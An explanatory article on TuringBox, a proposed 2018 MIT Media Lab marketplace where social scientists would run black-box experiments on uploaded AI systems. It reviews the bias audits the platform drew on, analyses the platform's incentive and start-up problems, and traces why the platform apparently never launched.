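# TuringBox: the MIT Media Lab's proposed marketplace for studying machine behaviour

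## What problem was TuringBox meant to solve?

TuringBox was a proposed online platform for testing how AI systems behave. Ziv Epstein, Blakeley Payne, Iyad Rahwan and six colleagues at the MIT Media Lab described it in a March 2018 preprint, *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap*. Some users would upload algorithms, and others, many of them social scientists, would run experiments on those algorithms. The group demonstrated the platform at an AI conference in July 2018, but there is no known record of a public launch.

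TuringBox grew out of a complaint that Rahwan and his Media Lab colleague Manuel Cebrian made in a 2018 essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*. They wrote that the people who build AI systems are almost the only ones who study how those systems behave, and that these builders mostly check whether a system does its intended job, such as whether a spam filter agrees with human labels or a self-driving car gets from A to B in bad weather. Rahwan and Cebrian thought such tests extremely useful to engineers, who need a common yardstick, but not enough for society. They argued that algorithms now affect racial discrimination, the stability of stock markets and the spread of rumours, and that computer scientists have no formal training in these subjects.

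### Machine behaviour

As a remedy, they proposed a new discipline, machine behaviour, which they defined as "the scientific study of behavior exhibited by intelligent machines". Its practitioners would observe machines and experiment on them, much as researchers can study animal behaviour without examining the animal's physiology.

People often cannot work out how an algorithm will behave by reading its code. One reason is that a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers set during training, has internal states that people cannot easily interpret. Rahwan and Cebrian compared reading source code for signs of ethical conduct to scanning a brain for signs of a good person. Another reason is that companies keep the algorithms that filter news or recommend products as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot read them. Some behaviour is also emergent, meaning that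 it appears only once a system interacts with the world and with other systems. Trading programs, for example, can fall into patterns in a live market that their programmers did not foresee.

Rahwan and Cebrian also appealed to work by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computability, which showed that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has certain properties. This is weaker support than they suggest, and complexity and secrecy are better arguments. People can still prove things about particular programs, and watching a program run a thousand times does not establish what it will do on the next run.

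They cautioned that studying a machine's behaviour does not imply that the machine is a moral agent. When a dog bites a bystander, the owner is responsible, but it is still worth knowing how dogs behave. They also said that researchers should not treat machines as if they were people or animals, because machine behaviour may be of a different kind altogether, "even alien".

### Black-box testing in three studies

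Black-box testing means studying a system only through its inputs and outputs. Epstein and colleagues described it in the terms of a laboratory experiment, in which the researcher picks a stimulus, varies it systematically between treatment groups, feeds it to the AI system and measures the output. They tabulated three published studies that fit this pattern.

In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Latanya Sweeney tested how Google's advertisements varied with the name being searched. A search for her own name had brought up an advertisement reading "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" from Instant Checkmate, a seller of public records that held no arrest record for her. She collected 2,184 full names of real people and grouped them by whether the first name was given mainly to black or mainly to white babies. She searched for each name on google.com and on reuters.com, a news site that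 carried Google's advertisements, and noted which Instant Checkmate advertisements suggested an arrest. On the Reuters site, the word "arrest" appeared in 291 of the 488 advertisements for black-identifying names (60%), compared with 308 of the 638 for white-identifying names (48%). A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. On Google's own site the shares were 92% and 80%, though the 80% figure is based on only 66 advertisements.

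Sweeney could not tell from outside why this happened. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same wording for groups of last names, regardless of first names, which left open how far Google's technology was picking up a bias already present in society. The preprint describes her study a little loosely, listing the system as Google's search engine, reached through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to send requests to another). Sweeney studied the advertisements, not the search results, and she got them from the ordinary websites, typing in 1,373 of the names by hand.

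The second study did go through APIs. Joy Buolamwini, also of the Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Their stimulus in *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) was a set of portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They rated skin type on a six-point scale from dermatology and sorted the portraits into four groups by gender and skin type. The behaviour they measured was the error rate in each group.

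| Program | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that published only the first column could call its product ready for everyone. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments could have explained the pattern, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were consistently good, and found the same pattern. On those portraits, Microsoft's program made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but had an error rate of 23.8% on darker-skinned women.

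Personalised pricing online is hard to tell from noise, since two shoppers may see different prices only because stock has changed or their requests reached different data centres. In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), Hannak, Soeller and colleagues measured this noise by running one treatment in every experiment twice. Any difference between the two identical runs was noise, so they counted only differences above that level as a response to the customer. The stimulus was a customer profile, the systems were 16 retail and travel sites, and the measured behaviour was the prices shown and the order of the products. The team found personalised results on nine sites in tests with 300 real users. They also used invented customers so that they could vary one feature at a time: the browser, the operating system, whether the customer had logged in, and previous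 clicks or purchases.

Most of these controlled tests found nothing, but some found price differences. Cheaptickets gave logged-in customers a different price on about 5% of hotels, $12 lower on average, and Travelocity took about $15 off a similar share of hotels for people browsing on Apple's mobile devices. Home Depot charged Android users different prices on about 6% of products, but the average difference was 41 cents.

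On Expedia, the travel site, the twins never matched each other, but each perfectly matched some unrelated treatment, day after day. Hannak and colleagues guessed that the site was randomly assigning visitors to one of three groups and recognising them by their cookies, the small files a website leaves in a browser. As they expected, a browser that deleted its cookies after every request moved from group to group. Two of the groups saw more expensive hotels nearer the top of the page. Expedia's staff confirmed that the company ran such tests on its users. These findings cover only the spring of 2014, and the team stressed that their method could detect personalisation but never rule it out.

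### Three barriers

Each of these teams had to build its own tools or data. Sweeney gathered names from search pages, Buolamwini and Gebru assembled and labelled portraits, and Hannak's group wrote separate code to read each site's pages. Epstein and colleagues gave three reasons why AI systems were so seldom studied this way.

The first problem was researchers' incentives. AI researchers make their names by quickly publishing new systems, so they have little reason to replicate old ones or to release the code that would let others do so. The preprint cites a finding that only 6% of 400 authors at two top AI conferences had shared their new algorithm's code. The figure came from the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen, who presented it as a share of 400 algorithms, according to Futurism's *The specter of replication*. The survey behind it, in Gundersen and Kjensmo's *State of the Art* (2018),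 covered 400 papers, of which only 325 were empirical. The preprint mistakenly refers to authors instead of papers, but this does not change its point.

This has changed somewhat over time. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 papers from five AI conferences, and found that the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. *Position* (2026), which covers a partly different set of conferences, put the share at around 50% and found that many of the links were dead. Many papers also released the code for training a model but not the trained model. That matters a great deal for the study of machine behaviour, since anyone who wants to examine such a system must first pay to train it. Open code also makes replication easier but does not reward anyone for doing it.

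The second barrier is expertise. Studying a program that informs prison sentences requires some knowledge of criminal justice as well as computing, and AI researchers have few incentives to learn a new social field for every system. Social scientists already have that knowledge, along with training in experimental design and causal inference. Rahwan and Cebrian, both computer scientists, admitted in Nautilus that their social science collaborators had often found their research questions ill-formed.

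The third problem is access. Companies keep their data and models private, and large models need computing power that many researchers lack. Even when a system is open to anyone, a social scientist may not know how to install it from a code repository or send requests to a company's API.

The three model studies only partly fit this diagnosis. Computer scientists did most of the work in all of them, as one would expect if access was the real obstacle, since they could write the software for the experiments. But the studies also show that computer scientists could ask good social questions when they cared to, sometimes by drawing on work in other fields. Sweeney took most of the first names in her study from earlier research by economists on discrimination in hiring and on how parents name their children.

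### The AI knowledge gap

According to Epstein and colleagues, these barriers create an AI knowledge gap, in which the number of distinct AI systems grows faster than the number of studies characterising their behaviour. Rahwan and Cebrian called this divergence "hypothesized" in Nautilus. The preprint offers a measurement of it, which Epstein and colleagues call proxy evidence.

They took all 7,241 papers published from 1987 to 2017 at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (then NIPS, now NeurIPS), one of the leading meetings in machine learning, and sorted them by the wording of their abstracts. A paper counted as introducing a new model if its abstract contained "new", "novel", "we propose" or "we introduce". It counted as a study of existing models if its abstract contained "we study", "we examine", "we compare" or "we analyze" and none of the first four terms. Over time,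 the running total of papers introducing new models grew far larger than the total for studies of existing ones.

An invented abstract shows how the rule works:

> We examine how four published translation systems choose pronouns for nurses and engineers. We compare their choices across six languages.

This abstract has two phrases from the second list and none from the first, so it counts as a study. If it also mentioned "a new set of test sentences", the word "new" would make the paper count as a new model, even though it still contains no new model. The same happens to any abstract with phrases from both lists, so the rule overcounts new models and undercounts studies. It also counts a new proof or a new dataset as a new model.

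Applying the rule to the three studies that the preprint gives as examples is a fairer test. None of them appeared at NIPS. Sweeney published in a computing magazine, Hannak's group at a conference on internet measurement, and Buolamwini and Gebru at a conference on fairness in 2018, after the count had ended. Even if all three had appeared at NIPS in time, the rule would not have counted any of them as studies. It would have classed *Gender Shades* as a new model because the abstract mentions "a new facial analysis dataset", and it would have excluded the other two because they contain no phrase from either list. The verbs in the three abstracts are "evaluate" and "investigate", and neither is on the list.

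Counting papers at NIPS is also a problem because Epstein and colleagues themselves remark that AI conferences often reject papers that offer no technical advance. If they are right, people who study the behaviour of existing systems will send their work elsewhere, and the count will miss it.

Running totals also exaggerate the imbalance, because the gap between them widens whenever one kind of paper outnumbers the other, even if the balance between the two stays the same. If a conference accepts 80 papers with new models and 20 studies every year, the totals differ by 600 after ten years and by 1,200 after twenty.

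So the figure cannot measure the AI knowledge gap or show that studies were falling proportionally further behind. It also doesn't count deployed systems, which were the ones that worried Rahwan and Cebrian. It does support the claim about incentives. Over thirty years at one of the field's most prestigious conferences, authors advertised novelty much more often than they announced a study of something that already existed. The rule's bias towards new models exaggerates that difference, but probably does not account for all of it.

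## How was TuringBox supposed to work?

The "Box" in the name comes from animal psychology, and "Turing" presumably honours Alan Turing. The group said on TuringBox's website that it took its inspiration from the animal behaviourists of the 1930s, who studied animals in closed boxes. A box let them control the conditions, give every animal the same stimulus, measure each response in the same way and repeat the experiment easily. A March 2018 article in The Economist, which Low (2018) reposted as *To Understand Digital Advertising, Study Its Algorithms*, named B. F. Skinner of Harvard, the best known of these researchers. He built boxes that exposed an animal to food, light, sound or pain, and observed how it behaved. Rahwan hoped to do something similar with software.

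### The box

The unit of study on TuringBox was a box, which consisted of a stimulus, one or more AI systems, and a way of measuring what the systems did. Examiners would create boxes, and contributors could browse them and add algorithms.

Buolamwini and Gebru's study of gender classifiers would fit in one box. If a fourth company released a gender classifier a year later, someone could add it to the box and get comparable figures without collecting the portraits again. Epstein, Payne and colleagues emphasised this advantage in *TuringBox*, the three-page paper for their July 2018 demonstration at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). They complained that researchers can often test only a single system, such as one image-analysis API, when they would like to test every commercial one.

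### From upload to result

Suppose a graduate student has written a program that guesses people's ages from photographs. She uploads it to TuringBox as a Python or JavaScript file. Programs of this kind must take an image and return a number, so the platform checks that hers runs on dummy data in that format. If it does, the platform adds the program to its codebase and automatically compares it with the other age-guessing programs there on accuracy, fairness and any other qualities that examiners have defined.

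A sociologist wants to know whether such programs overestimate the ages of people who work outdoors. In a graphical interface, he selects the student's program and four others, then uploads portraits of farm workers and office workers whose ages he knows. The server runs all five programs on the portraits and returns their guesses, and he compares the average error for the two groups. He can do all this without writing code or asking anyone for a copy of their program.

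The uploaded programs run in a virtualised sandbox, a sealed-off environment that strictly limits what they can do. Without one, a contributor could damage the platform's servers or use them for private purposes. Epstein and colleagues said the sandbox also ensured that algorithms were "performing the advertised computation", but this is an overstatement. A sandbox can stop a program from opening files it shouldn't, and the dummy run can show that a program takes an image and returns a number. A company could still pass both checks by uploading a cleaned-up version of its product instead of the one it actually uses.

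Examiners could also start a study when no suitable algorithm existed, by posting what Epstein and colleagues called a machine intelligence task, a request for contributors to build the algorithm. The sociologist might ask for an age-guessing program that does equally well on farm workers and office workers, and supply the portraits for testing it. Social scientists could thus influence what engineers built as well as criticise it afterwards. The website gave the marketplace two purposes, studying existing systems and producing "new, socially-aware systems".

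### Three scopes of access

The age-guessing program is an easy case because its author supplied the code. Epstein and colleagues' March 2018 preprint distinguished three scopes, or levels, of researcher access to an AI system, and said that a sufficient platform should handle all three.

| Scope | How the researcher reaches the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code in hand | Runs the program on a local machine or on the platform's servers | An open-source text classifier |
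| Remote API | Sends requests to the owner's servers through an official channel | The gender classifiers that Buolamwini and Gebru tested |
| "In the field" | Uses custom scripts to observe a system that has no official channel | The shopping sites that Hannak and colleagues tested |

For the remote and field scopes, contributors would upload a script that reached the AI system, rather than the system itself. MIT Media Lab's *TuringBox* project page described these scripts as software that interacts with AI systems "already on the Internet". Examiners could then use a script without knowing how it worked, which would have saved them a lot of labour. The Economist reported that the group of Alan Mislove, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who co-wrote the price study, often spent months writing code before it could gather any data.

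The further a system is from the platform, however, the less control an examiner has over the experiment. An examiner with the code can run the same version repeatedly, but a company can change the model behind an API without telling anyone, so a difference between two runs may have nothing to do with the stimulus. In the field, the researcher does not control the setting either, which is why Hannak and colleagues ran one treatment twice. A shared script would not remove the need for such precautions, and someone would have to repair it whenever the website changed.

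People were also most interested in these less controllable systems. The preprint's table of model studies lists two done through an API and one done in the field, all without access to the code. A workshop version of *TuringBox* (2018) adds another field study done without the code, which looked at whom Google's image search shows for various search terms.

### The two demonstrations

Epstein and colleagues planned two case studies for visitors to the IJCAI demonstration, one on images and one on text. Both used commercial systems.

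The image study was meant to test whether commercial image-analysis programs treat people differently according to body type, which the group described as a previously unexamined source of bias. Visitors would choose which programs to test and whether each should return descriptive labels, demographic guesses, or a score for how unsuitable each picture was for viewing at work. The group supplied a set of images labelled by body type, but visitors could upload their own or use a webcam. They could then look for unequal treatment by a single program or by commercial programs as a class.

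Such a test might show, for instance, that a program gives higher unsuitability scores to pictures of larger people in swimwear than to pictures of slimmer people. That result would be hard to interpret, because two photographs of different people also differ in pose, lighting, background and the cut of the swimsuit. The examiner would need either closely matched pictures or so many that these differences averaged out. The paper does not explain how the group chose or matched its images.

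Text makes this easier, because an experimenter can change one word and leave everything else alone. The second case study used this approach on sentiment classifiers, programs that score how positive or negative a text is and that companies use to sort customer reviews, among other things. Visitors would enter words related to gender, ethnicity or age, and the system would swap one for another, such as "white" for "black", throughout a large collection of texts and measure how much the scores changed. Epstein and colleagues noted that most earlier research had looked for bias in the components of language systems, and that few people had tested complete systems in use.

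The paper gives no formula, but the simplest measure that fits its description is a mean difference between paired sentences:

D = (1/n) × Σ (s(bᵢ) − s(aᵢ))

Here n is the number of sentence pairs, aᵢ is the original sentence in pair i, bᵢ is the same sentence with the word swapped, and s is the classifier's score. On average, the swap makes no difference if D is zero and lowers the score if D is negative. The sentences and scores below are invented. Scores run from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).

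| Original sentence | Score with "white" | Score with "black" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| My white neighbour mended the fence. | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| A white man stood outside the bank. | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| The town elected a white woman as mayor. | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| She wore a white dress to the party. | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.30 |

The differences add up to −0.60, so D is −0.60 / 4 = −0.15. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the swapped word, so that word must have caused the change if the classifier always gives the same sentence the same score.

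But the last sentence is about a dress, so it shows how the classifier treats colours rather than people. Without it, D is −0.30 / 3 = −0.10. Epstein and colleagues wanted a large body of text to make the measure robust. A large sample does reduce the influence of any one odd sentence, but it also contains more sentences about dresses, so someone has to restrict the swap to sentences in which the word describes a person.

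The average can also hide a strong effect of ethnicity. If a classifier raised half the scores by 0.3 and lowered the other half by 0.3, D would be zero even though ethnicity changed the score of every sentence. So an examiner should also look at the individual differences. Comparing companies requires care too, because their classifiers may use different scales, such as −1 to 1 and 0 to 100.

Visitors could also act as contributors by uploading a pre-trained neural network and watching the platform check it, add it to the codebase and compare it with the algorithms already there.

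The three-page paper describes these demonstrations but does not report any results, such as whether the group found bias. It also does not name the commercial programs or give the number of images and sentences. It is evidence of what the group had designed, and perhaps of what it had built.

### Points instead of money

Neither side of the marketplace would be paid. Contributors would earn reputation points for each upload, depending on how well the algorithm did on accuracy, fairness and the examiners' other measures. TuringBox would also automatically compare their algorithms with rival systems, which researchers otherwise have to find, install and run themselves.

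Uploads would help with replication too. Researchers who want to compare their system with an older one often have to rebuild the older one from its published description, and they may get a detail wrong. On TuringBox they could run the designer's own version. Epstein and colleagues also counted it as an advantage that designers would bear responsibility for any aberrant behaviour by the algorithms they uploaded. This would benefit the public, but it also gives designers a reason not to contribute.

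The main attraction for examiners was access to many systems without having to program. They would also earn points for the quality of their studies, as judged by their peers and by contributors. Contributors would therefore have a say in the reputation of examiners who may have criticised their algorithms. The group published no formula for the points and no safeguard against this conflict of interest.

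Epstein and colleagues compared their plan to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for small payments. Mechanical Turk had let social scientists run large experiments on people cheaply, without bringing participants into a laboratory. The group hoped TuringBox would do the same for experiments on machines.

The comparison works well for the examiners, since both platforms make experiments much easier to run, but less well for the other side. Mechanical Turk pays its workers and was already an active labour market when social scientists began using it, so they did not have to persuade workers to join. They could also usually replace one participant with another, but an examiner studying how Facebook chooses what its users see cannot substitute a graduate student's news-ranking program.

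### The start-up problem

Economists call a platform like this a two-sided market. Rochet and Tirole (2002), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, give the example of video game consoles. Players want a console with plenty of games, and developers want to write for a console with plenty of players, but a new console has neither. Rochet and Tirole call this the "chicken-and-egg problem" and say that a platform must "get both sides on board".

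In their basic model, the share of possible deals that take place is the share of buyers willing to use the platform multiplied by the share of sellers willing to use it. If half the buyers and a tenth of the sellers are willing, 5% of the possible deals take place. If no sellers are willing, no deals take place, however keen the buyers are. The same would have applied to TuringBox, with examiners in place of buyers and contributors in place of sellers.

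Evans and Schmalensee (2010), in *Failure to Launch*, studied new platforms that people can easily join and leave, as they could have with TuringBox. They concluded that, under weak and plausible assumptions, such a platform needs enough members on both sides to launch successfully. Economists call this threshold critical mass, the level of participation at which a platform starts to grow on its own, according to ten Kate and Niels (2024) in *Critical Mass and Mature Equilibria for Two-Sided Platforms*. Evans and Schmalensee treated critical mass as a range of combinations of participation on the two sides, so a platform with many algorithms might manage with fewer examiners.

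Commercial platforms often deal with the problem by subsidising one side. Rochet and Tirole note that console makers treated players as a loss leader and made their money from developers, and that some conferences pay their star speakers while everyone else pays to attend. TuringBox had only reputation points to offer, and these are worth nothing on a platform that nobody visits. The automatic comparison has the same weakness, because the first people to upload algorithms would have little to compare them with.

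The group could have filled one side of the marketplace itself, though, and this seems the most promising way to start. It supplied both the AI systems and the datasets for the demonstration. If its programmers had written a few dozen scripts for well-known commercial APIs, that might have been enough to attract the first social scientists, who would not have cared where the scripts came from. Maintaining the scripts would have taken steady work, but no company would have had to join.

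### Selective uploading

Even a busy marketplace could have attracted an unrepresentative set of algorithms. A contributor's points depended partly on fairness, so an owner who suspected that an algorithm was biased had good reason to keep it off the platform. Examiners would then mostly study algorithms whose owners expected them to do well, and would find less bias than exists among algorithms in general.

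In theory, public suspicion could answer this worry. If the public assumed the worst about every missing algorithm, the owners of fairly good ones would upload them to avoid suspicion. The public would then grow more suspicious of the rest, until only the owners of the very worst held out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this reasoning in a laboratory game in which one player could choose whether to reveal information to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Players therefore often benefited from hiding bad news, and there is little reason to think that the public would judge a missing algorithm more shrewdly.

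Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, a real platform where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

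Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when nobody cheats. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with some random error, the highest score will be about two standard deviations too high on average.

LMArena, which runs the site, defended testing before release in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that this bias vanishes quickly as users vote on the released model, and it planned to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes correct an inflated score, but they provide no information about the versions that a company chose not to publish, which someone looking for harmful behaviour would most want to see.

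Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently, with no right to withdraw it. That rule would not have been enough for TuringBox, because contributors could test their own code privately before uploading it. But TuringBox had an advantage over a fixed ranking, because examiners could keep inventing new tests. For example, someone who wrote an age-guessing program might check it for differences between men and women but not think to test it on farm workers.

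Epstein and colleagues could best reply that a system's owner does not have to be the one who uploads it. Anyone could contribute a script that calls a commercial API, so the company's wish to hide a bias would matter much less. This is a strong reply for systems that have an API, and all three companies in Buolamwini and Gebru's study had one. But it fits badly with the points system. As the group described it, contributors earn points according to how well the algorithm performs, with no exception for scripts. A volunteer who connected TuringBox to a badly biased face classifier would have helped examiners greatly but scored poorly on fairness. It would have made more sense to reward scripts according to how many examiners used them.

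Epstein and colleagues also expected some companies to take part voluntarily, to show that their algorithms were free of bias. In the workshop version, they suggested that TuringBox, or a platform like it, could act as an outside auditor and certify companies for the ethical behaviour of their AI systems. Companies that expect to pass are the most likely to apply, so certification alone would not remove the self-selection. It could if large customers, such as hospitals or government departments, refused to buy algorithms without a certificate. A company with a biased product would then lose sales by staying away, which is a much stronger incentive than reputation points.

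## What became of TuringBox?

In March 2018, Rahwan planned to finish the TuringBox software by the summer, according to The Economist. He said he would release the code soon afterwards under an open-source licence. After that, he planned to spin a non-profit out of MIT to run the platform. The magazine described the project as in the earliest stages of development.

The group presented TuringBox at IJCAI in July, so some version of the software was probably running by then. There is no sign that Rahwan carried out the rest of the plan.

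### The public record

Web searches find no TuringBox code repository, launch announcement or non-profit. A search by name on the preprint server that hosts the group's March 2018 paper finds no study run on the platform. The code could still be in a private repository, and a researcher could have used the platform without naming it in a title or abstract. But a marketplace has to advertise for users, so a public launch would probably have left some trace. Rahwan's group did launch the Moral Machine, a website that collected people's views on moral decisions by self-driving cars and other machines, and it led to a 2018 paper in Nature.

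The group wrote on the TuringBox website's question-and-answer page that "this is not yet a functional site". It promised the full version soon and invited visitors to sign up for news of the launch. The page is undated, but it quotes The Economist's article, so the site was still unfinished some time after 24 March 2018.

The Economist had written that the Turing box, "if it works as intended, could help turn the tide". When the group quoted this, it replaced the condition with an ellipsis, so readers could see that words were missing but not that the magazine's praise was conditional.

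The TuringBox project page on the Media Lab's website still describes TuringBox in the present tense, with no launch date or status. It lists Epstein and eight colleagues, all marked as past members of the lab. The same nine people wrote the March preprint, which is the only publication on the page. The page omits the IJCAI paper and Casey Jisoo Hong, who wrote that paper with the other nine. Apart from the membership labels, it seems that nobody has updated the page since the spring of 2018, so the lack of later papers there is weak evidence that the work stopped.

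The MIT Media Lab also lists TuringBox among Rahwan's archived projects. This is weak evidence about TuringBox in particular, because the Moral Machine is on the same list.

### Where the researchers went

In April 2019, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced in *New Director* (2019) that Rahwan would head its new Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin. He remained an associate professor at MIT until June 2020, according to his profile on an MIT website, *Iyad Rahwan*. Machine behaviour is the first of the center's three guiding concepts, so he continued with the subject.

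Epstein finished his doctorate at the Media Lab in 2023. He worked on misinformation and co-wrote a paper on Yourfeed, a research tool that imitates a social media newsfeed. After two years at Stanford he returned to MIT, where he studies how to audit the values that social media ranking algorithms amplify, according to his speaker biography from Yale FDS, *Ziv Epstein*. TuringBox was meant for similar work.

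Payne moved to another Media Lab group, Personal Robots, to study how to teach children about the ethics of AI. By January 2025 Payne was a PhD student and had led a paper on fat people's experiences in online communities, according to co-author Casey Fiesler's *News Archive*. TuringBox's image demonstration had also dealt with body type.

### Reluctant companies

Rahwan knew in 2018 that many digital advertising companies would not want to upload their algorithms for inspection, so he planned to begin with less sensitive systems, such as open-source language-processing software. The Economist reported that his ultimate goal was to study the algorithms that the largest technology companies valued most, such as Facebook's newsfeed and Amazon's product recommendations. He wanted to observe them in conditions as close as possible to normal use, which would require the companies to give independent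 researchers access to their systems and data.

Companies had reasons besides commercial secrecy to refuse. The article came out during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a digital lobbying firm accused of improperly obtaining Facebook users' data and using them to aim political advertisements in the 2016 American presidential election. The firm denied the allegations. The Economist pointed out that a leak from academic research could do as much damage as one from a careless business partner. It suggested that researchers might have to work on sensitive data inside a company's offices, as scholars read rare books inside a library, perhaps with independent umpires to watch both sides. Facebook told the magazine that it was looking for a way to work with researchers while protecting its users' data, but it gave no details.

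Even if a company had been willing, its newsfeed algorithm would have been hard to test on TuringBox. An age-guessing program needs only a photograph, but a newsfeed algorithm chooses posts for a particular person, using information about that person's friends and past behaviour. If Facebook had uploaded its algorithm with real users' data, TuringBox would have held the kind of material at the centre of the scandal. Examiners could have invented users instead, but they would not have known whether the algorithm treated invented users like real ones. Success with open-source language software would have shown that the platform worked but would not have solved this problem.

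Outside researchers could still do some work without the companies' cooperation. Mislove, who was working with Rahwan's group, had recently shown that Facebook's software was leaking users' phone numbers to advertisers. He had also found new ways to audit the software for racial bias. The TuringBox group built its own July demonstration around commercial APIs, which it could use without persuading any company to upload its code.

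### Machine behaviour without the platform

The research programme soon reached a much larger audience than TuringBox had. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian et al., 2019), a review article in Nature, set out the new field. Its 23 authors included Mislove, as well as biologists, economists and employees of Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Only Rahwan, Cebrian and Nick Obradovich had also co-written the TuringBox preprint.

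They never mention TuringBox by name. They cite the preprint twice, first when arguing that researchers should measure more than benchmark performance, and later when calling for work across disciplines. Neither passage mentions a marketplace. To organise interdisciplinary work, they look to universities and government funding agencies, which they think could help design large, neutral and trusted studies.

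Rahwan and colleagues sort research on machine behaviour by scale, into studies of individual machines, collectives of machines, and hybrid systems of machines and people. They divide studies of individual machines into within-machine studies, which compare one machine's behaviour under different conditions, and between-machine studies, which compare different machines under the same condition. The questions in this table come from their article, and the last column applies them to TuringBox.

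| Scale | Example of a question | Could a box answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, between machines | Do advertising platforms respond differently to the same inputs? | Yes, if scripts can reach the platforms |
| Individual, within one machine | Does a program that predicts reoffending behave unexpectedly on data unlike its training data? | Yes, if the examiner has such data |
| Collective | Might trading algorithms interact to create a market crisis? | Not by testing each algorithm separately |
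| Hybrid | Do news-filtering algorithms alter the distribution of public opinion? | No, because a box contains no people |

A box suits between-machine studies best, since it gives several systems the same stimulus and measures them in the same way. It can also support many within-machine studies, such as the sentiment test that swaps "white" for "black". It is less suited to studying how a system changes over time or how its training data shaped it. A finished neural network on TuringBox's servers would not have changed, and examiners would have needed its training program to retrain it on different data.

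Testing each machine separately can miss the behaviour that matters in a collective. Suppose two online shops use pricing programs, one of which charges 10% more than its rival and the other 2% less. If an examiner gives each program a rival's price of $20, the programs set prices of $22 and $19.60, and neither looks strange. Once they respond to each other, every full round multiplies the price by 1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078, and after 30 rounds a $20 product costs about $190. The examiner could predict this spiral from the two separate tests because the rules are simple. Real trading algorithms may learn from the market as they trade, which makes such predictions much harder.

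The group might have extended TuringBox to cover some of this. In the preprint, Epstein and colleagues wanted to let examiners test systems in "environments" as well as on samples of data, and a simulated market could be such an environment. The simpler version they described for IJCAI ran algorithms only on data that an examiner supplied.

Hybrid systems are even harder to study in a box, because people respond to the machine and the machine then learns from their responses. Rahwan and colleagues wanted researchers to study these feedback loops outside the laboratory and over long periods. Facebook's newsfeed, the system Rahwan most wanted to study, affects what people read and click, and their clicks affect what it shows them next. A box could show how the algorithm ranks a fixed set of posts for a fixed user, but not how months of such rankings affect the user.

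In the Nature article, Rahwan and colleagues also aimed to explain machine behaviour, not just describe it. They borrowed four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how an individual acquires it, what function it serves and how it evolved. Black-box tests can reveal a behaviour but often can't explain it. For example, Rahwan and colleagues suggest that a social media site that maximises engagement may increase political polarisation, while a site that does not may go out of business. A researcher would have to study the market as well as the algorithms to find out whether this is why such algorithms spread.

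### Legal risk

Rahwan and colleagues warned that this research could get people into legal trouble. To work out how a company's algorithm behaves, a researcher may have to invent a persona or hide their identity, which can break the site's terms of service. A company might take legal action if the findings hurt its reputation. It was unclear whether breaking terms of service could lead to civil or criminal penalties under laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US ban on unauthorised access to computers. Rahwan and colleagues thought this uncertainty might put researchers off.

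This mattered for the scripts that TuringBox was supposed to use to reach systems "in the field". Hannak and colleagues had used invented customers in their study of shopping sites, and a shared script would have let many examiners do the same. That would have saved labour, but it could have spread the legal risk to social scientists who did not know how the script worked. If the scripts ran on TuringBox's servers, a company could have blocked all of them at once or sued the non-profit. The group did not discuss this problem in its three papers on TuringBox.

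Experiments on live systems can also affect ordinary users, and Rahwan and colleagues called for careful ethical oversight of such experiments. A university can send a single study to an ethics board, but an open marketplace would have needed its own way to review experiments proposed by strangers.

### Why the project stopped

The group has given no known public explanation for the missing launch, so the reasons are a matter of inference.

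Companies' reluctance can explain why TuringBox never included Facebook's newsfeed, but it is a poor explanation for why the platform never launched at all, because the group could have opened a smaller version with open-source programs and commercial APIs. Legal risk is a poor explanation too, since it mainly concerned scripts for systems without an official channel.

Rahwan's departure is a more plausible explanation. The Max Planck Institute announced it nine months after the IJCAI demonstration, too late to explain by itself why he missed his summer deadline, although he may have been planning the move for some time. His departure would have made a later launch less likely, because he was the one who intended to set up the non-profit.

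The most likely explanation is that nobody had the job of running the platform. Epstein and Payne were research assistants, and both went on to other research. A public TuringBox would have needed people to repair scripts, check uploads, help examiners and pay for servers year after year. Academics get little credit for such work once they have published the paper. Epstein and colleagues had complained that AI researchers have more incentive to produce new systems than to go back to old ones, and the same incentives probably worked against TuringBox.

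## Do other platforms now do what TuringBox was meant to do?

Other platforms and laws now do most of what the group planned for TuringBox, but separately. Researchers can download models, compare commercial chatbots and share tests. It is still hard to run a controlled experiment on a newsfeed or a shop's recommendations.

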